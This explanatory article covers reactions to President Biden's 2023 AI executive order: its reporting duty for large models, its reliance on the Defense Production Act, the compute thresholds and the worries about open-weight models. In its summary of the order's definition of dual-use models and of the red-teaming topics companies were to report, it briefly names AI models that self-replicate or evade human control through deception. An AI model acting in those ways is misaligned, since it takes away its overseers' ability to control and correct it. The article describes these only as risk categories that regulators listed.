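# Reactions to President Biden's 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence

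## What the order required, and how AI companies and safety advocates received it

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use ...". An executive order directs the executive branch without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, on subjects from housing discrimination to visas for engineers. One short passage, section 4.2(a), applied directly to private companies. It required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. Much of the debate in the following weeks was about that passage and what it might lead to.

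Before the order, AI developers had made only voluntary commitments to the government. In July 2023, Biden announced that seven of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would follow safety guidelines, but he warned that Congress would still have to pass AI legislation, Fox News reported. By the end of October, 15 companies had signed on, according to Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*. In *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order*, Jones (2023) explained that the order legally required companies to share information they had previously volunteered to share.

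Biden signed the order on the same day that the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and two days before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Vice President Kamala Harris was to leave for the summit the day after the signing. At the summit, 28 countries, including China, issued the Bletchley Declaration, which GZERO Media (2023) described as a statement of intent with little means of enforcement. Companies and advocates were therefore responding to three announcements at once, often in a single post, and their praise for one is easily mistaken for praise of another.

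### The reporting duty

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense. The requirement applied first to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Their ongoing reports were to cover topics including the physical and digital protections around the training process and any current or planned training of such a model, so the duty could begin before a model existed.

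The order also covered model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model. Companies had to report who owned the weights, who possessed them, and what measures protected them from theft.

Companies also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harmful or unintended things. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests, but it had 270 days to do so, long after the reporting duty was due to start. For the interval, the order listed the subjects on which companies should report their own results:

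- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and building exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation by the model

The interim rule covered "any" red-teaming that the company "has conducted", so a company that had run no tests on these subjects had no results to send. Several early accounts missed this. Platformer said that companies must perform safety tests, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted in statements CNAS (2023) released on signing day that the most powerful systems would get rigorous testing before release. The text might even have discouraged testing, since a company that tests for problems has to report what it finds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI for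 readers worried about its dangers, shared that concern but also expected pressure to test, because a large developer with no tests to report would look careless.

The last item in section 4.2(a) applied to a wider group. It required any company, individual or organization that acquired, built or possessed a large-scale computing cluster (many machines connected in one data center) to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

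Three weeks later, the Brookings commentary *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) warned that the government would be building databases of how companies protect their models and where the biggest computing clusters are, which is exactly what foreign spies want. The objection is a good one, but it bears more on how officials handle the reports than on whether they should ask for them. The commentary itself recommended that the government collect the information on the assumption that someone will eventually steal it.

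### Which models counted

Section 3(k) defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powering offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

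A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities, because the test was what the model could do without those safeguards.

Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive Order*, thought this definition mostly excellent and especially liked its wording on easy modification and non-experts. His one reservation was that he read "tens of billions" as a minimum of 20 billion parameters, while he expected that a 13-billion-parameter model might one day be dangerous enough to qualify. He also wondered how many 19-billion-parameter models would now appear. The definition had little practical effect at first because, until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, a computing threshold determined who had to report. For most models, this was 10^26 operations in training.

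### What the order left out

The order contained no licensing system, so companies did not need permission to train or release a model. It created no new liability for harm, and section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release, regardless of what companies reported. Mowshowitz wrote that developers must report what they are doing but can do what they want.

In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) said the government would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used". That would be an approval system, which the order does not contain. Some of the early confusion was understandable, since experts were commenting before they had the full order. Tim Fist, also at CNAS, wrote on signing day that it was unclear from the text released by then whether the government could block an unsafe model. He added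 that an executive order cannot create regulatory powers that the Constitution or Congress has not granted.

The 2023 order's reporting duty included nothing like the restrictions the Commerce Department imposed in 2026, when it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of June, a reversal that Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticized as volatile.

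### What the companies said

On October 31 the White House (2023) published 27 statements, presenting them as applause for the order from members of Congress, technology companies and civil-society leaders. The six members of Congress were all Democrats. Civil-rights groups and unions, including the AFL-CIO and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, praised the order. Some of the statements contain little or no praise. The entry from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, is a tweet saying that the order would come out that day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's entry is a single appreciative sentence, but its longer statement in Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order* also included complaints about short deadlines and agencies that might exceed their mandates. The collection has no statements from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

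Among the large developers, Microsoft came closest to endorsing the order. Its president, Brad Smith, called it "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology" and tied it to the July commitments. Google's Kent Walker said that the company was "reviewing" the order and that he was confident its existing practices would align with the order's principles. His statement committed Google to nothing and implied that it would have little to change. Amazon's spokesperson supported "the safe, secure, and responsible development of AI technology" in general terms and offered to help government customers carry out the order.

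In an emailed statement to Jones, OpenAI said it was "grateful" to Biden and Harris for their leadership and for helping the federal government make use of AI. Inflection AI, one of the July signers, welcomed the order in half a sentence of *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*.

Anthropic responded in more detail on November 5. In *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), it said it was "encouraged" by the new model-evaluation work assigned to NIST, supported a pilot program to give academic researchers computing power and data, and suggested more money for NIST. Anthropic had asked for such measures before, but they all concern what the government would do. Neither its post nor the statements from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI mention what the companies themselves would have to report.

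By contrast, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called fears about AI a "moral panic" and warned against premature regulation, in remarks that Fortune (2023) reported on the first day of the summit. He was talking about AI regulation in general, so his remarks are weak evidence of what Meta thought of the order.

The most enthusiastic businesses had no models large enough to fall under the order's reporting rules. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud-storage company Box, called the order "the gold standard" for regulating AI at the time. Digimarc, which sells digital watermarks, was pleased that the order included watermarking. Eight AI and security companies joined the policy firm OpenPolicy in welcoming the order, which would create demand for AI security.

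The big developers may have been careful because the order demanded little of them and they saw no reason to oppose it. Platformer's reporter, who attended the signing, concluded that it created paperwork but no hurdles, and that the industry was "being regulated largely on its own terms". Or the developers may have been avoiding a firm position until agencies wrote the detailed rules. Axios (2023) pointed out that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice, a trade association that attacked the order, and to industry groups that welcomed it. A company with such memberships can leave its associations to argue either side. Both explanations fit the companies' statements, and under either one the statements are not evidence that the companies wanted the reporting duty.

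### Why safety advocates welcomed a mild rule

People who feared catastrophic harm from AI were mostly pleased, although they had more reason to be disappointed because many of them wanted binding limits. Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions that reached him, described the mood on the worried side as "cautious optimism". He cited, among others, Helen Toner, a policy researcher who then sat on OpenAI's board, for a thread on the many good things in the White House's summary.

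Organizations responded similarly. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind an open letter that spring that urged a pause in training the largest models, called the order "a major first step towards regulation" in its newsletter, *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, called it an "important first step." The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, gave a more restrained assessment in *AI Safety Newsletter #25*: the order did not oblige companies to adopt adequate safety practices, but it did give the White House "visibility" into how they developed models and managed risk.

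Knowing who was training very large models was useful on its own, because a government without that information can hardly judge whether the training is dangerous. Before the order, the government depended on companies choosing to disclose it.

Advocates also valued the order's definitions. The order put AI models, model weights and quantities of training computation into federal rules as things an agency could define, count and ask about. One sympathetic reader argued by analogy that a new fire-safety standard for restaurants is fairly easy to pass when the law already defines "restaurant", and much harder when the drafters must first define it. On this view, the definitions could outlast the modest duty they served. Researchers were using them within months. In their reply to NIST's request for information about its tasks under the order, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024), all of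 GovAI, focused on dual-use foundation models as section 3(k) defined them.

The order did almost nothing to restrict what developers could do. The Center for AI Safety wanted legally binding commitments that would prevent companies from releasing unsafe systems. In the same newsletter, the Future of Life Institute promoted a tiered federal licensing system run by a new oversight body. GovAI's article objected that building an apartment block involved more public oversight than building a frontier AI model. Mowshowitz noted that the opening statement of purpose mentioned national security but not existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The closest reference was the clause in section 3(k) about models that escape human control.

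People who cared mainly about disclosure were less happy. *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, an article on the technology publisher O'Reilly's site, was hopeful at first but became "far less positive" in an update based on the full text, because the order would not affect services already in use, such as ChatGPT. The researchers Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, whom Platformer quoted, saw a "glaring absence" of transparency requirements, for example on training data and the labor used to label it. The reports required by the order would go to the Commerce Department, not to the public.

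### The first step toward what?

Opponents of the order took the phrase "first step" literally. They argued that safety advocates praised a reporting rule because the advocates expected it to expand into control over who may train a model and how large it may be.

The charge is largely right about what these advocates wanted, and they made little effort to hide it. The Future of Life Institute praised the order and, a few paragraphs later, asked for licensing. Mowshowitz called the order a "prelude to potential government action in the future" and listed what might come next, including safety requirements for training and deploying large models and restrictions on foreign access to computing power. When critics said the order laid the groundwork for regulating computing power, he agreed that it partly did. He favored such regulation because he knew of no other proposal that could plausibly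 hold back dangerously capable systems until someone had worked out how to make them safe.

He thought many of the critics were writing about rules that did not exist, treating a reporting requirement as if it were already a ban. He granted that regulation often does ratchet upward, as they feared, and said he would gladly oppose it in most other industries. He advised readers to be sorry about the order if they never wanted the government to regulate AI, and glad of it if they wanted rules within a few years. That seems the fairest way to put the disagreement, since the two camps could agree on everything in section 4.2(a) and still differ about whether further regulation would be good.

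Mowshowitz also mentioned a danger that the critics had no reason to raise. People might mistake the order for real action, and it could then crowd out the laws he wanted. Fist expected that anyone hoping for tougher regulation would have to wait for Congress, and in the speech announcing the order, Biden asked Congress to act. Almost three years later, Congress had still not set up a basic framework for advanced AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that he had expected one after he testified to lawmakers in 2023.

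## The Defense Production Act as the legal basis

An executive order cannot create new powers over private companies, so the reporting requirement had to rest on an existing law. Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Cold War law that presidents have mostly used to speed up the supply of weapons and, during the pandemic, ventilators and vaccines. Republicans in Congress attacked that choice, and some people who wanted the reports were also uneasy about it. Mowshowitz, for example, backed the order but disliked this use of the DPA.

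### How the Act works

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and modeled it on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. Neenan and Nicastro (2023) explain in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* that four of its seven parts, called titles, lapsed in 1953, including those that contained the powers to requisition property and to fix wages and prices. Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

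Under Title I, a company must accept an order that the president considers necessary for national defense and fill it before its other customers' orders. The Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021). Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments to companies that will expand production of something the country needs for its defense.

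Section 705, in Title VII of the Act, lets the president demand information, reports and sworn testimony from "any person" and inspect records and premises. The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the Act. Congress amended the section in 2003 to state that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The president must issue regulations ensuring that, before an inquiry starts, officials define its scope and purpose and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data.

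Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be small for a company that trains the largest models, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Baker quotes President George H. W. Bush, who cautioned when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992 that using Section 705 in peacetime "would intrude inappropriately" in the lives of people who own and work in businesses.

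Biden's order cited the Act as a whole, without mentioning section 705, and gave its aim as "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the order gave no other statutory authority for the reporting duty, and concluded that section 705 was the closest fit.

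The order's rules on foreign cloud customers have a different legal basis from the reporting duty. They would make American cloud companies report when a foreign person uses their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and make foreign resellers check their customers' identities. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, which opens the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden said that these rules relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law requires a declared national emergency, and Biden relied on one declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. The complaint that he used emergency powers without an emergency therefore does not apply to the cloud rules.

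### The argument for using it

The order did not set out its legal reasoning, but the text of the Act supports a fairly simple argument.

The legal argument starts with the meaning of "national defense", because every major power in the Act has to serve it. In 1950 the term covered little beyond the armed forces and atomic energy. Congress later added energy production, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and, in 2009, homeland security. Critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model lists nearly the same harms, which may be deliberate. A model that can find and exploit software flaws automatically could help someone attack a power grid or a bank, and learning about such a model early is a way to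 protect them. This argument requires only that AI models be able to damage critical infrastructure, not that they be critical infrastructure themselves.

The next step in the argument is section 705, which lets the president compel information for the purposes of the Act. If those purposes include protecting critical infrastructure, and a developer's test results are relevant to that, the president can require the developer to share them.

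Lawyers had thought about applying the Act to AI before Biden did. Two and a half years before the order, Baker concluded that it "applies to the constellation of technologies known as AI" and that section 705 had an obvious use there. But Baker's examples were questions about supply, which are different in kind from asking whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon. They included where to find more computing capacity, how to create data sets, and which American firms could make equipment that the country had to buy abroad.

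### The objections

Thomas Kimbrell and James Czerniawski, who work for the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and its foundation, argued against Biden's use of the Act in *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, published in The Hill. Their article contains several complaints, some stronger than others.

They wrote that Congress meant the Act to prevent shortages in wartime and national emergencies, and that Biden had fabricated an emergency by treating AI as one. Their account of the Act's purpose fits its history well, but their complaint about emergencies is legally weak. Section 705 applies whenever the Act is in effect, whether or not an emergency has been declared. The Defense Department also uses Title I hundreds of thousands of times a year, which it could hardly do if each use required a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The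 DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would add such a condition to Title I, rather than to section 705, by limiting priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. There would be little reason to add that limit if the law already contained it.

Kimbrell and Czerniawski also objected that the order applied to developers with no government contracts. That would be unusual under the better-known parts of the Act, but section 705 permits this because the section applies to "any person."

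They said the order did not explain how the government would protect the trade secrets companies sent it, and they repeated the Brookings warning that the reports would attract foreign spies. The order did not need to create a confidentiality rule because section 705 already has one. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose its information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to a year. The rule does not stop foreign hackers, so it does not answer the objection about espionage.

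Finally, they complained that Biden had bypassed Congress. They compared the order to two other Biden policies that the Supreme Court blocked, the cancellation of student debt and the vaccine-or-test rule for large employers. The comparison seems strained because those policies affected millions of people and, in the case of student debt, hundreds of billions of dollars, while the reporting duty only required a few companies to provide information. But the underlying worry is reasonable. If protecting infrastructure from possible misuse is enough to justify compulsory reports, a president could demand them from many industries without asking Congress.

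A narrower legal objection is harder to answer. Ashley Mehra, then a law student, made it in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, shortly before Trump returned to office. Mehra accepted that section 705 is broad and seems to give the president wide discretion over reports. But the information must help to administer the Act, and the Act's other powers are mostly about obtaining goods. Mehra argued that the reports Biden required looked more useful for designing future AI regulation than for producing or protecting anything. In support, Mehra cited *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision that required a clear connection between an executive order and the purposes of the law behind it.

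Some of the required reports meet that test better than others. A list of the country's largest computing clusters looks much like a traditional survey of industrial capacity, but results of tests for self-replication do so only if one accepts the infrastructure argument. A court could have upheld the requirement to report clusters and rejected the requirement to report those test results.

Mehra also raised the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless it said so clearly. The argument depends on the order placing a large burden on companies, but Mehra conceded that specific cost figures were not readily available. Mehra thought a rewritten order that demanded security information to counter specific foreign threats would have a much better chance of being upheld under the Act.

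Some critics went further and doubted that AI had much to do with defense. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the reporting duty a "backdoor licensing regime" and said that nobody had yet proved AI vital to national defense. The argument about defense has since become less convincing. In June 2026 Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

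### Republicans in Congress

Conservative commentators quickly called the order an overreach. In mid-November the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government’s private sector regulation* (2023) quoted its own columnist James Rogan, who thought it unconstitutional for agencies to use the order to regulate private companies. Republican lawmakers focused on the Defense Production Act.

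At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on December 13, 2023, the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said the order's scope was very broad and "moves us into a permission based approval process", Axios reported. Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that the department did not see it as an approval process and called it "really just an information gathering exercise". Khan was right about the text, but he did not address McMorris Rodgers's point about where the order was heading.

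McMorris Rodgers also complained that Biden had used the Act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, a use closer to the Act's original purpose of getting things built. Kimbrell and Czerniawski, by contrast, thought that presidents used the Act too freely.

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota was milder. After a Senate forum on AI and national security the week before, he told reporters that some in his party were concerned about the use of the Act. He did not question Biden's intentions, but said "we'd like to do this with legislation". Many supporters of the order wanted legislation too. But Axios found that members of both parties were moving cautiously because they feared slowing American companies down, so in practice the alternative to Biden's order was probably no reporting requirement at all.

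The criticism was sharper by March 21, 2024, when a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing titled *White House Overreach on AI*. According to the transcript (House Oversight Committee, 2024), the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, called this use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the Act lets the government promote and prioritize production but not act as a gatekeeper for new technology. That is a fair summary of Titles I and III, but it omits section 705, which lets the government seek information and does not itself promote production.

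Mace also said that developers would have to notify the government if they were "even considering" new AI systems. This was an exaggeration, since the duty applied only to companies that were developing very large models or had demonstrated an intent to do so.

The most detailed legal testimony came from Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who worked for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology. Chilson argued that the Act allows a president to spur production in an emergency but not to supervise an industry on an "ongoing" basis, as the order put it. He said that the Act addresses one danger, that American industry will be unable to supply what the country needs for defense and disaster recovery, and that the order never mentioned such a danger. He thought it could not easily have done so, because the United States already led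 the world in AI and the order itself described AI capabilities as advancing rapidly. He accepted that Biden could lawfully direct the government's own use of AI and ask agencies to apply the powers they already had.

The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, praised the order for balancing innovation with equity and quoted Republican witnesses from an earlier hearing who had called it an important step. In his opening statement, he did not mention the Act or answer the legal charge that the hearing was largely about.

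### What happened to the reporting power

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The department put the rule among its existing regulations on industrial surveys under section 705, which suggests that officials read the Act much as Chilson had guessed. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office.

No court had settled the question by January 2025, when Mehra was still discussing how judges might rule if a case came before them. Lawsuits over the Act are rare. Baker found that, apart from disputes over foreign investment, most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. A challenge would also have needed a company willing to bring it, and the big developers had shown no wish to fight the reporting requirements.

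While campaigning in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order, and he did so through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The cancellation ended the reporting duty but did not change section 705, so whether a president can use that section to impose a similar duty is still an open legal question.

Trump signed his own order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. It avoids the question by asking companies to cooperate. The order tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It invites developers of those models to give the government access to a new system for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive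 order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that an earlier outline had a 90-day window and that the final order explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance.

The 2026 order seeks access to the models themselves before release, which goes beyond the information about them that Biden's order required. Participation is voluntary, however, and the Congressional Research Service warned that this could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also noted that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, much as the Brookings commentary had said of the reports required under Biden's order.

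NetChoice, which had attacked the 2023 order, supported Trump's general approach but worried about the precedent and feared that under later presidents the framework "will not remain voluntary" unless Congress added safeguards or passed a national law. Republicans and their allies had raised much the same concern about Biden's reporting requirement.

The Defense Production Act has stayed in use, and the Trump administration has applied it broadly. By October 2026 the administration was turning to the Act to increase gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This would have forced the company to supply its product on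 the government's terms, a far more aggressive use of the Act than asking for test results, as Biden's order had.

Kimbrell and Czerniawski had suggested that Congress consider letting the Act expire in 2025 if it could not agree on major reforms. The Act lapsed at the end of that September, and in November Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense bill then extended it to September 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and a stopgap funding law extended it to December 11, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill to renew it for five years. Even if the Act lapsed again, the president would keep the power to demand information for two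 years under section 705.

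## The computing threshold and the fear for open models

The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from "any person", but Biden's order demanded it from very few. Section 4.2(b) set three numerical limits, and the reporting duty applied to:

- models trained with more than 10^26 operations
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations
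- computing clusters in a single data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second when training AI

An operation is one step of arithmetic, either on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part (a floating-point operation, or FLOP).

The limits were provisional. The order's text in the Federal Register directed the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with the department's technical conditions, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update those conditions regularly. Critics often treated the 10^26 limit as permanent, though they were right that nobody knew what would replace it.

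### What the numbers meant in practice

The cluster rule covered roughly those facilities that could train a reportable model within a month. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the model limit of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, the same training would take about 29 days.

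In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of reaching the model limit of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. At 40% efficiency, 10^26 operations would take 34.7 million hours of chip time, which would cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the total to $104 million. On the older A100 chip, the cost was about $119 million without that allowance. He thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run.

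At the same chip speed, a cluster at the limit would need about 50,000 H100s. The biological limit was a thousandth of the general one, so by Clark's method, training a model past it would cost about $104,000, which a university laboratory might be able to afford. Supporters who said the duty fell only on a few giant companies overlooked this limit. Mowshowitz considered it but did not expect registration to matter much, and his example of a developer that might have to register was Google.

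The general limit was also far higher than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which started at "tens of billions" of parameters. *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, an article in the newsletter of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, equated 10^26 operations with roughly one trillion parameters. A common rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and developers at the time often aimed for about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters then needs about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations, which reaches 10^26 when N is about 900 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released that July, used less than 1% of the limit, with 70 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens.

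OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, its best model in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. CSET (2023), a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, also wrote that no existing system was thought to meet the threshold. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that existing systems from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all met it, although a White House spokesperson expected the rules to cover only new models. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that CSET was right. The reporting requirement mattered for the next generation of models, because companies had to report training that they were still planning.

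### Does computation measure danger?

A count of operations measures how much computation went into training a model but doesn't directly measure what the model can do. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani doubted that a computing threshold, or any other criterion fixed in advance, could predict how risky a particular model would be. Their clearest example was fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Once a developer has released a model's weights, other people can cheaply change its behavior this way without having to register the result. Developers who found the reports a burden might also keep their models just below the threshold. The industry could then split into two tiers, one with models of any size and the other with models kept small enough to avoid reporting.

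The main reply is that computation is the best measure available before a model exists. A developer can estimate it when planning a training run, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds by arguing that training computation corresponds to performance, "with occasional surprising leaps". Jeremie Harris, who runs the AI security company Gladstone AI, made a similar case to Canadian legislators in testimony available on openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that developers can improve a model's results after training, but said that computation limits the underlying model's abilities. He called computation an imperfect yardstick but "the best yardstick we have at the moment".

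Mowshowitz suggested that tests of a model should also cover lightly fine-tuned versions of it, perhaps those made with up to 1% of the original computation. That would help with models above the limit, but the government would not learn of a model below it or of that model's fine-tuned versions.

These objections would be very strong against a rule that banned models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or treated those below the threshold as safe. They are weaker against a rule that used the threshold to decide whom to ask for information. Narayanan and colleagues themselves thought the reports, taken together, could help the government better understand the risks.

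### Would the limit catch more and more people?

Computing gets cheaper, so each year more developers can afford a fixed number of operations. If the price halved every two years, the training run that Clark priced at $104 million would cost about $3 million after a decade. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had this trend in mind when he warned of "the government regulating private individuals' computing at an exponential rate", in a post reproduced in *Safety First* (Wolfe, 2023) for the libertarian magazine Reason. Ng, who had helped found Google's AI laboratory, was "quite concerned about the reporting requirements for models over a certain size", according to *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024).

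The order told the Commerce Department to keep its conditions up to date, so officials could have raised the limit as computing became cheaper. They could also have lowered it, and Mowshowitz thought they might need to. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so 10^26 operations will produce a more capable model in a few years than they did in 2023. If the purpose is to find dangerous models, the limit may have to fall even as more firms become able to reach it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post already thought 10^26 was much too high for a rule that only required reporting.

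Graham and Mowshowitz described two trends that can both continue. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the limit if the goal is to cover only the richest companies, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it if the goal is to track a level of capability. The order did not specify which goal the Commerce Department should follow.

Mowshowitz also thought that a broad rule would do little harm as long as it required only reports. A company with an obviously harmless system could state how much computation it was using, where, and which standard tests it had run. He agreed that the harm would be different if the government later attached other requirements to the same threshold.

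### Rules for models or rules for uses

Ng's deeper complaint was that the order regulated the technology rather than its applications. *White House Moves to Regulate AI* found "much good" in the order but called foundation models "the wrong focus", and preferred rules for applications with known risks, such as medical devices, self-driving cars and software that decides who gets a loan. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng compared AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology whose benefits far exceed its harmful uses. He wrote that he and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted to separate rules for the technology from rules for its applications. Jeff Amico, another critic whom Wolfe quoted, objected to treating computing power, "an inherently neutral technology", as a dangerous resource.

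This seems right for most of the harms people worried about in 2023. A hospital's diagnostic tool can misdiagnose patients whether its developer used 10^22 or 10^26 operations to train it, and a health regulator is better placed than the Commerce Department to notice. Most of the order dealt with particular uses and harms.

Regulating uses of AI is a weaker approach against someone who intends to break the law. Making a biological weapon is already illegal, so another rule against using AI to make one would add little. Mowshowitz argued that once a sufficiently capable model is freely available, people will do whatever it makes possible, and that a government trying to police uses would have to watch what everyone asks their models to do. Watching a few large training runs would be less intrusive. His argument depends on models becoming that dangerous, which Ng did not expect. Ng told the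 Washington Post, in a report republished by Stars and Stripes (2023), that he had trouble seeing how humanity could go extinct.

Opponents also feared that the government would move from keeping a registry of large training runs to requiring companies to get licenses. Licensing had powerful supporters. Microsoft, asked for comment by the Washington Post, pointed to testimony in which its president, Brad Smith, had supported licensing by an independent government body. Narayanan and colleagues opposed licensing and accepted that the registry might lead to it. They argued that enforcing a license requirement would take "increasingly draconian global surveillance" as the cost of training a model of a given ability falls. But they thought the government could also use the registry in ways more compatible with openness.

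### What the order asked about open models

The fear of licensing was greatest among people who work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In 2023 most people called these models "open source". Developers cannot recall released weights or control what others do with them, so any rule that holds developers responsible for later uses could amount to a ban on releasing weights.

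The order contained no such rule, but it required developers above the computing threshold to describe the physical and digital measures that protected their weights. This requirement was a poor fit for companies that give their weights away. Mowshowitz joked that such a company could comply by emailing that its protective measure was to post the weights on a file-sharing network. He was right that the order only required companies to describe their protections, not to have any. Supporters of open models still had reason to dislike the requirement, since it treated secrecy as normal. Mowshowitz was also unlikely to reassure them, because he said he would favor a ban on releasing models that turned out to need protection.

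Section 4.6, on open weights, imposed no restrictions but gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on the benefits and risks of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and to recommend policies to the president. According to the section, open weights can help innovation but also let users remove a model's safeguards.

The day after Biden signed the order, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness signed by LeCun, Ng and others. The signers argued that public access and scrutiny make AI safer, and rejected the idea that only tight private control of foundation models could protect society. They accepted that openly available models carry risks, but pointed out that proprietary ones do too. Mozilla had timed the statement for the Bletchley Park summit, so it is better evidence of what openness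 advocates wanted from governments in general than of their views on the order.

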